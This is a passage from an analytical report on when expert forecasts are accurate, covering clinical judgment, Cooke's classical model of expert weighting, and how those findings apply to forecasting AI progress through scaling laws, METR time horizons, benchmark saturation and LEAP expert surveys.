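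Explaining how something could work is also different from knowing whether it will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on thousands of scientific advances. GPT-5.4 correctly picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. But it did little better on advances published before its training data ended, so the questions may have been a poor test of foresight. The researchers didn't give specialists the same questions.

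### Experiments and trends

The academics in the key-pressing study beat the public more clearly than the social scientists in the tournaments did. An experiment compares groups that differ in one respect, so a forecaster needs to understand only that difference. A national trend in racial bias also depends on elections, news and other events that year, so a theory about one cause of bias is little help in predicting the overall level.

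This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differed in other ways. DellaVigna and Pope gave their forecasters three results from the same experiment, while the tournaments took place in an extraordinary year. A better test would be to ask the same specialists to predict both how much a training course reduces racial bias and how much the national average will change over the following year.

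The physicists, chemists and biologists got most of their questions wrong, so controlled conditions are not enough to make forecasts accurate. They did badly partly because scientists seldom spend months on an experiment whose result they already know, so published experiments leave out many of the easy predictions, much as Tetlock left "dumb questions" out of his study of political experts. A chemist who misses most results in new papers could still predict thousands of routine reactions correctly.

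### What publication teaches

Scientists read results all the time but seldom get feedback on their forecasts, because they rarely write any down. Someone who reads that a treatment worked can easily believe they expected it. DellaVigna and Pope argue for collecting forecasts before a study's results are known, partly because this shows how far the results depart from what researchers believed. In 2020 DellaVigna and the economist Eva Vivalt opened a website that collects such forecasts for social science studies.

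Journals also publish a misleading sample of results. Suppose researchers test 200 ideas, of which 60 are right. Their experiments detect 48 of the 60 and wrongly support 7 of the other 140. If journals publish only the 55 positive results, readers never see the other 145, like the manager who never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Readers may then conclude that ideas in this field nearly always work. This could be one reason traders expected too many psychology and economics findings to replicate.

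Laboratory work can give scientists better feedback than journals do. A chemist who expects a reaction to work may find out the same afternoon whether it does, and sees failures as well as successes. This may be how the specialists in the natural sciences learned which results were predictable, although nobody has tested this explanation.

There is little evidence so far that scientists forecast more accurately after their earlier forecasts are scored. In the theory-building study, scientists whose predictions had been less accurate changed their explanations more after seeing the data, while the amount that language models revised theirs was only weakly related to how wrong their predictions had been. But Li and colleagues did not ask for a second set of predictions, so they could not tell whether the new explanations would lead to better forecasts. The Forecasting Collaborative let teams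 compare their first forecasts with the outcomes and then revise them. The revised forecasts were no more accurate than those of teams that had just joined, but one round of feedback is very little compared with the daily feedback that weather forecasters receive.

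## Can accurate experts be recognised before the outcome is known?

Even in fields where experts forecast well, some are more accurate than others, and people who need a forecast have to choose among them before the outcome is known. Most people judge experts by their years of experience, professional standing or apparent confidence. A record of scored forecasts would be more direct evidence of accuracy, but few experts have one.

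### Experience

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, the research programme that compared clinicians with formulas, also examined whether experience makes clinicians more accurate. In 2009 Paul Spengler and colleagues combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians, who had made judgments such as diagnoses and predictions of how patients would fare. Clinicians with more education or practice were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). A randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would have about a 53% chance of being more accurate than one from the less experienced group.

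Spengler and colleagues describe this effect, a d of 0.12, as a gain in accuracy of almost 13%, which sounds much larger. They probably used a standard conversion that treats a d of 0.12 as the difference between being right 47% and 53% of the time. That difference is six percentage points, which is about 13% of 47.

The original studies dated from 1970 to 1996, and training has changed since then. A follow-up of research from 1997 to 2010, covering 6,685 clinicians, found nearly the same effect (d = 0.16, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26), which raises the 53% to about 55%.

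One of the older studies found a far larger gap, d = 1.71, between people with considerable clinical experience and people with none. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen experienced person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 89% of the time. Both results make sense if accuracy rises quickly with a little knowledge and then levels off. For example, if people with no training are right 50% of the time, those with one year 65% and those with ten years 67%, a study that compares one year with ten will find almost no difference, while a study that includes untrained people will find a large effect.

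In 1980, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong concluded that knowledge of a subject beyond a minimal level adds little to the accuracy of forecasts of change. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) repeats Armstrong's remark that he "could find no studies that showed an important advantage for expertise". Camerer and Johnson took a similar view in *The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment*, a review of tasks such as choosing students and predicting reoffending.

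DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment shows the same pattern. Slate Star Codex Abridged, a blog summary of the results, gives an average error of about 416 points for random guessing, 271 for online workers, 187 for undergraduates, 171 for doctoral students and 169 for academics. Undergraduates' average error was therefore about 229 points lower than that of random guessing, and academics' was only about 18 points lower still.

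These comparisons are weaker evidence about learning than they appear, because they are between different people at different career stages. Older clinicians may have learned a lot on the job but started with worse training, which would hide their progress. Studies that cover a narrow range of experience also can't distinguish a plateau from slow, steady improvement.

The plateau may also come later in some fields than in others. Much of the evidence concerns mental health, where feedback is poor, but experience has improved judgment in physics and weather forecasting. Grawitch adds in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that many tests give experts a fixed set of facts, which keeps them from using a large part of their skill, knowing what to find out next. That is a fair criticism of studies in which clinicians read a prepared file, but it doesn't explain Tetlock's results. His political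 experts could draw on everything they knew, and long experience still made little difference.

### Confidence

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether confidence and accuracy rise together as people learn more about a case. He gave 32 clinical psychologists and students the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%.

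All the questions concerned one man, whose story may have been unusually uninformative. But the experiment shows that an expert can become more confident simply by reading more, so a client can't tell from that confidence whether the extra material was useful.

Oskamp studied how confidence changes as the same people learn more, but someone choosing between experts needs to know whether confident people are more accurate than hesitant ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. At that correlation, a clinician with above-average confidence has about a 55% chance of above-average accuracy. The relationship was weakest in studies that, like Oskamp's, used repeated judgments.

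Miller and colleagues conclude that confidence is more closely related to accuracy than most researchers had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But a positive correlation doesn't mean clinicians are well calibrated, since the more confident ones can be more accurate than their colleagues and still be overconfident.

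Confidence may be more useful for choosing among one person's forecasts. For example, the natural scientists who predicted new results in their own fields could tell fairly well which of their predictions to trust.

### Reputation

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts can recognise the best judges among their colleagues. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about their subject. Each group then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, discussed the answers and estimated them again.

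The specialists agreed closely about status. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings, even though some participants knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop.

Status was a poor guide to accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. In a group of 20, however, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. The average across the six workshops, weighted by size, was about 0.18 in both rounds. With so few questions, luck also affected each person's score, which tends to hide any real relationship. The results are therefore about as consistent with a weak link between status and accuracy as with no link.

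Most of those questions were about existing facts. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues describe an exercise in which 58 experts predicted 13 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached at the next survey. Some individuals did better than the average of their group, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials.

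A client can average several people's forecasts instead of choosing one expert. In the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the answers of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate. In the key-pressing study, averaging helped much more than choosing people with better credentials. A single academic missed by an average of 169 points, while the averaged forecasts of five academics missed by 114 and those of five undergraduates by 115.

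### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A direct way to find accurate experts is to test them. *Cooke's classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, does this for questions that existing data can't answer. Organisations have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the danger from a volcano on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes the *target questions*, which the client wants answered, and usually 10 to 15 *calibration questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
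2. For each question, every expert gives three figures: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration answers for *statistical accuracy*, which measures whether true values fall where the expert's probabilities imply, and for *information*, which is higher when the expert's probabilities are more concentrated.
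4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually giving no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.
5. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

The three figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. For an expert who answers N questions, the analyst calculates

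I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each interval and pᵢ is the share that should have. An interval with no true values adds nothing to the sum. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I. Roughly, it shows how often a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least this badly.

The table compares two imaginary experts who each answer ten calibration questions. The second expert gives ranges about half as wide as the first's, which roughly doubles the information score.

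| | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the low figure | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high figure | 0 | 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.0036 |

The careful expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Statistical accuracy can vary by a factor of hundreds or thousands between experts, while information varies much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for being wrong too often. Real experts often resemble the second expert. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 530 experts from 49 studies and found that about three-quarters had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

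The method rewards experts for knowing how uncertain they should be rather than for being close to the truth. Hemming and colleagues give the extreme example of an expert whose middle figure is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The scoring rule places exact hits in the second interval, so this expert could fail the test because too many true values fall there.

### How much is gained by weighting experts?

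The natural alternative to Cooke's method is to weight every expert equally, which needs no calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Testing them on the target questions would be better, but those answers seldom arrive in time, so researchers set aside some of the calibration questions for the test.

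Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how the method performs on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions in half in 13 studies and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of these 26 comparisons, but each study supplied two, so the comparisons were not fully independent.

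Removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well and deserve equal weight. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The weighted forecast for the removed toss then gives tails only a 32% chance. If we remove one of the heads instead, the forecast gives heads only a 32% chance.

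Later tests used larger groups of questions. Colson and Cooke calculated weights from every possible selection of about 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested them on the remaining questions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues expanded the set to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42 of them.

Most of this advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, equal weights had a slightly higher average statistical accuracy (0.54 against 0.43), but performance weights were considerably more informative. A client who wants a usable range may therefore prefer performance weights, while someone designing a dam, who mainly fears a value outside the range, may prefer equal weights.

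The gain from weighting experts by performance is also modest for single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle figures produced typical errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly. The weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%, and that reduction was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

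Cooke nevertheless advises people who want better forecasts to look for better experts instead of bigger crowds. In 40 panels, averaging the experts' middle figures was barely better than picking an expert at random, and far worse than using the expert with the highest statistical accuracy. Averaging may have succeeded in the key-pressing study because scores there fell within a fairly narrow range, whereas some experts on the panels were wrong by factors of thousands or more. One wild guess can make a mean very inaccurate, and taking the median of the panel would remove much of that error.

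Critics doubt that a short test can measure expertise well enough to justify weighting experts unequally. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weighting was unlikely to bring significant benefits because valid and reliable measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke objected in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the public data on how experts had performed.

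Those data do show that the differences between experts are not all luck. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts, each with a random mixture of real people's answers. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. If the experts differed only by chance, we would expect this in only two or three panels.

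It is harder to tell exactly which experts are better. In one study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. When the analysts recalculated the weights using different selections of 13 questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of those eight, it ranged from none of the total to all of it. Dawes found that equal weights can beat fitted ones when there are too few cases, and the same problem affects weights for experts. A short test can identify someone who is wildly overconfident but can't reliably rank the good experts.

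### From short-range to long-range questions

A high score on calibration questions is evidence that an expert will do well on similar questions, but the target questions may be quite different, particularly when they concern the distant future. An expert on ice sheets may have to estimate sea levels many decades ahead, whereas the answers to calibration questions must be available now or soon. The shuffling test shows only that experts' skill persists across the calibration questions, so it can't establish that they will do well on the target questions.

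Scores on short-range forecasts should predict long-range accuracy best when the same causes decide both outcomes. A demographer who estimates this year's births accurately should also be good at forecasting how many children will start school in five or six years, because most of them will have been born this year. That accuracy is weaker evidence that the demographer can forecast the number of births in 30 years, which depends on the decisions of people who are now children.

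Some of the skill may apply at any horizon, because an expert who gives honest ranges on short-range questions has at least shown a willingness to admit uncertainty, and that habit could help with long-range questions too. But an expert can know how much something can change in a month without knowing how much it can change in 20 years, so expertise can vary by horizon as well as by subject.

Even a good test of short-range forecasting skill is much less useful for identifying long-range forecasters if the two skills are only weakly related. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with short-range skill, which has a correlation of 0.3 with long-range skill. If test scores are related to long-range skill only through short-range skill, their correlation with it is just 0.21. Someone with an above-average score would then have about a 57% chance of being an above-average long-range forecaster.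 The 0.3 is only an assumption. Forecasters' accuracy did persist between seasons of the tournament run by American intelligence agencies, but the questions in each season had similar time horizons, so this doesn't show how closely short-range and long-range skill are related.

If long-range outcomes are close to unpredictable, choosing the best forecaster hardly matters. The accuracy of Tetlock's political experts fell towards chance on forecasts three to five years ahead, so there was little long-range skill for a short-range test to detect.

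Burgman and colleagues recommend test questions like those the experts will have to answer, and suggest taking some from other places or earlier cases. Such questions can partly substitute for waiting decades for outcomes. An analyst could ask glacier experts how far an unfamiliar glacier retreated over a past 30-year period, giving them only the measurements from its start. This test would be easier than a true forecast because the experts would know how the world's climate had changed since then, but it would show whether their ranges were wide enough for 30 years of change.

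## Which questions about AI meet the conditions for expert accuracy?

Few AI researchers have a long record of scored forecasts, so anyone deciding when to trust them has to start with the kind of question being asked. These questions vary widely. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It has asked them about scores on a coding test, the hiring of inexperienced workers and the chance that AI will cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity. There is no reason to expect the same people to forecast all three equally well.

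Questions about AI fall into roughly five kinds:

- the next value of a tracked quantity, such as computing power, a price or the score on a *benchmark* (a set of tasks for comparing AI models)
- the result of a specified experiment or training run
- the date of a release, or another company decision
- adoption, jobs and law
- first-of-a-kind events and risks decades away

The ratings below are judgments based on features of the questions, not on how accurate anyone has been, so resolved forecasts can test them.

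| | Tracked quantity | Experiment | Company decision | Adoption, jobs and law | First-of-a-kind or distant event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cues | Strong for some months ahead | Moderate | Strong for insiders | Weak to moderate | Very weak |
| Similar past cases | Dozens | Many small runs, few large ones | Dozens | Few | Almost none |
| Delay before the outcome | Weeks to years | Hours to months | Weeks to months | Months to decades | Usually decades |
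| Stability of relations | Moderate | Good within a project, worse across generations of models | Low | Low | Unknown |
| Private information | Useful | Very useful | Often decisive | Some use | Little use |
| Do practitioners score their forecasts? | Sometimes | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes, in surveys | Hardly possible yet |
| Closest field already studied | Inflation over the next few quarters | Scientists predicting results in their own field | A government's secret plans | Economic turning points and social trends | Politics many years ahead |

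If these ratings are right, AI experts should have their clearest advantage on experiments like their own and on company decisions they know about. They may forecast tracked quantities accurately but not much better than non-experts, because anyone can extend a published trend.

### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this. A *scaling law* is an equation for how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, more data or a larger model. A simple version is

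L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Suppose that a is 4 and b is 0.05. Runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18, so an engineer can predict a loss of 2.83 for a run with 1,000 units before anyone pays for it.

However, most people outside a laboratory want to know what a model can do, not what its loss is, and abilities may not improve as smoothly as loss. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%, and reaching 99% per step raises it to 82%. Someone who had tested only the weakest model might have concluded that the task was too hard for the better ones too.

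*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on whether the losses of small models predict how well larger models perform tasks. A simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes several more elaborate methods but still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

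An AI developer may therefore be like a financial analyst who can value a company but not predict its share price, because the developer has an excellent cue for one quantity while clients usually ask about another.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, tracks something closer to practical ability. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time the professionals needed. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them.

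A model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which a single time horizon doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters value the time horizon because it has grown so regularly. METR originally found that it doubled about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. The difference matters more for longer forecasts. At the slower rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours after one year and 54 after two, compared with 54 and 580 at the faster rate.

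In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), an AI researcher who now works at METR, describes how she used the trend to forecast AI progress in 2026. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. She gave about a 20% chance to anything under 15 hours and the same to anything over 40. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low.

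Cotra's method was sound by the standards of other fields, since she started from a baseline and adjusted it for a stated reason. Practitioners rarely publish numbers like these and then revisit them. The writer Benjamin Todd also did so, and in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he likewise concludes that his figures were too low.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the faster rate will last. The faster rate could partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, but an index that combines many benchmarks also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Progress may have sped up again since. In November 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Its central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised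 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, past growth rates will become a worse guide to future progress, and so will the intuitions of people who learned from them. Weather forecasters do not face this problem, because better forecasting computers do not change how storms develop.

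Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model developer who had watched horizons grow through the easier range might reasonably have expected growth to slow afterwards.

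### When a benchmark stops measuring

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If the model can do nearly all of them, METR can say only that the horizon is longer than its tests can measure. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells out every month knows only that demand was at least as high as her stock.

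The 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which surprised Cotra, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the wide interval to the model's success on some of METR's hardest problems. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even its enlarged task set nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

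Saturation also makes the result depend more on how the data are analyzed. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that spring, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about the human completion times affects the estimates. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could put individual horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasting the growth rate is therefore safer than forecasting whether a particular model's horizon will pass 20 hours.

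Adding new tasks can restore the measurement but change the quantity being forecast. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to the enlarged task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A forecast that exactly matched GPT-5's original score would have been much too low under the new one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

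A nearly saturated test can still answer some questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well an OpenAI model did without writing out its reasoning. The model solved so many of the tasks that its horizon could have been anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. The whole range was above that, so the test could show that progress had been faster than expected, but not by how much.

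Scores on small benchmarks are also unreliable because each problem counts for so much. In LEAP's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts were too cautious, but the jump exaggerates the change in ability because each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. The problems also change over time, so a later set could be easier or harder.

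Physical quantities have no such ceiling, and developers must plan and build a large data centre long before it opens. The same survey asked for forecasts of the capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median forecasts for 2030 were 92 gigawatts from experts, 86 from superforecasters and 83 from the public, all within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. This agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, since all three groups may have started from the agency's figures.

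### Experiments

Experiments give AI researchers their best opportunity to learn. A researcher who runs 20 small experiments a week sees about 1,000 results a year and, like a chemist, sees the failures as well as the successes.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to spend computing power on running it, as *TasteVal* (2026) notes. *TasteVal* tests AI systems' judgment about research by giving a language model the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments and their scores, and having it predict the new experiment's score. Nobody could get every answer exactly right, because two programmers can correctly implement the same description in slightly different ways, and even the same training process can give slightly different results when repeated.

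Choosing the better of two research ideas can be hard, even though it should be easier than predicting a score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of research ideas with known results. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search for related papers. Other studies have found that models choose the better idea more often than chance, so the difficulty seems to depend on the ideas and on how researchers use the models.

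*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests how well five models estimate the scores of 288 ideas before training. Human researchers could do the same by writing an expected score beside each of their planned runs. This would take little effort and would soon show who could predict results, but scientists rarely write down their expectations.

Frequent feedback has limits even for people who pay attention to it. A researcher who has spent two years making models answer faster has seen many results about speed and perhaps none about reasoning. Researchers also seldom discover that an idea they rejected would have worked, because they test only the ideas they choose. And what they learn can go out of date, since a technique that helped last year's models may not help this year's.

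The largest training runs, which outsiders care about most, are the hardest to forecast. Even a leading company carries out only a few, and each may combine more computing power with new methods and data. Experience with small runs helps to the extent that the same relationships hold at a larger scale. They often do for loss, but researchers may have little evidence for predicting particular abilities.

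### What insiders know

An AI model's release date depends on a few people's plans, and those people can forecast it better than anyone outside the company. Employees may know that a model has finished training, how it scored and what is delaying its release. Outsiders have little to go on except the pace of past releases, such as the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The closest parallel is American intelligence on Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, which drew on secret information and was more accurate than public forecasts.

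METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much evidence the public doesn't see. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence but removed from the published report most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Experts with private information may be able to tell whether a model is nearly ready but not how fast the field is moving.

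Insiders' forecasts of company decisions also need careful scoring. An executive who announces a release for June can make the forecast come true by releasing an unfinished model, much as central bankers can use interest rates to help fulfil their own projections. The executive may also be trying to impress investors, and employees who doubt the date may not be free to say so.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) found little sign that inside knowledge affects forecasts. It compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the questions mostly concerned broad trends, so the result is weak evidence about what employees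 know of their own companies' next releases.

### Adoption, jobs and law

Someone who can build an AI model may understand what it will be able to do next year and still misjudge how many firms will use it. Adoption depends on prices, habits, regulations and the work the firms do, and an economist or a hospital manager may know more about these. This would be another case of fractionated expertise.

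Benchmark results can mislead people about practical use. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs require knowledge of earlier decisions and cooperation with other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability and the companies' tasks were different. Still, given METR's own warnings, we would expect the benchmark-based horizons to be longer.

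AI may lag furthest behind on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. A forecaster who assumed that progress on checkable programming tasks applied to all office work would have expected better results.

LEAP's question about hiring resembles the social trends that many social scientists forecast poorly. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at 15 large technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but 7% by late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040. This is almost a "no change" forecast. It may be the best available, since the panellists disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy had caused the fall, but the share halved in two years and could easily move again.

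Experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses are more cautious than they look. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the higher figure implies that growth will slow. That may be right, since rapid growth often slows, but these forecasts will have to prove more accurate than simply extending the trend.

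The accuracy of legal forecasts can depend on the wording of the question. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the models had already been released, so a lawyer who had foreseen government intervention within weeks would have received no credit for it.

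### Events without precedent

Some of the most important questions about AI give forecasters the least opportunity to learn. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all economically useful mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert put the chance of it arriving by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

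The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists, so panellists have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

Many of LEAP's long-range questions are conditional on whether AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Such pairs show what experts think AI would change, but at most one forecast in each pair can be scored, because the two conditions can't both occur.

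Experts also disagree most where there is the least evidence. In LEAP's first surveys, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. Estimates of catastrophe differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts two estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, while the panel gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The panel's definition of catastrophe required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, which is much less than extinction, so the disagreement is larger than the gap between the two figures.

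Waiting would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 25% chance and another gives it 2%. The first then gives a 75% chance of no catastrophe and the second gives 98%, so if none happens, the outcome favours the second expert by only 1.3 to 1. This is weaker evidence than a single coin toss landing heads, which favours the coin having two heads over being fair by 2 to 1.

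Experts can still revise such forecasts as they see what AI does. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had seen nine months of new evidence, but they had no outcomes from which to learn how to convert that evidence into a forecast for 2040.

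## Have AI experts been more accurate where the conditions predict it?

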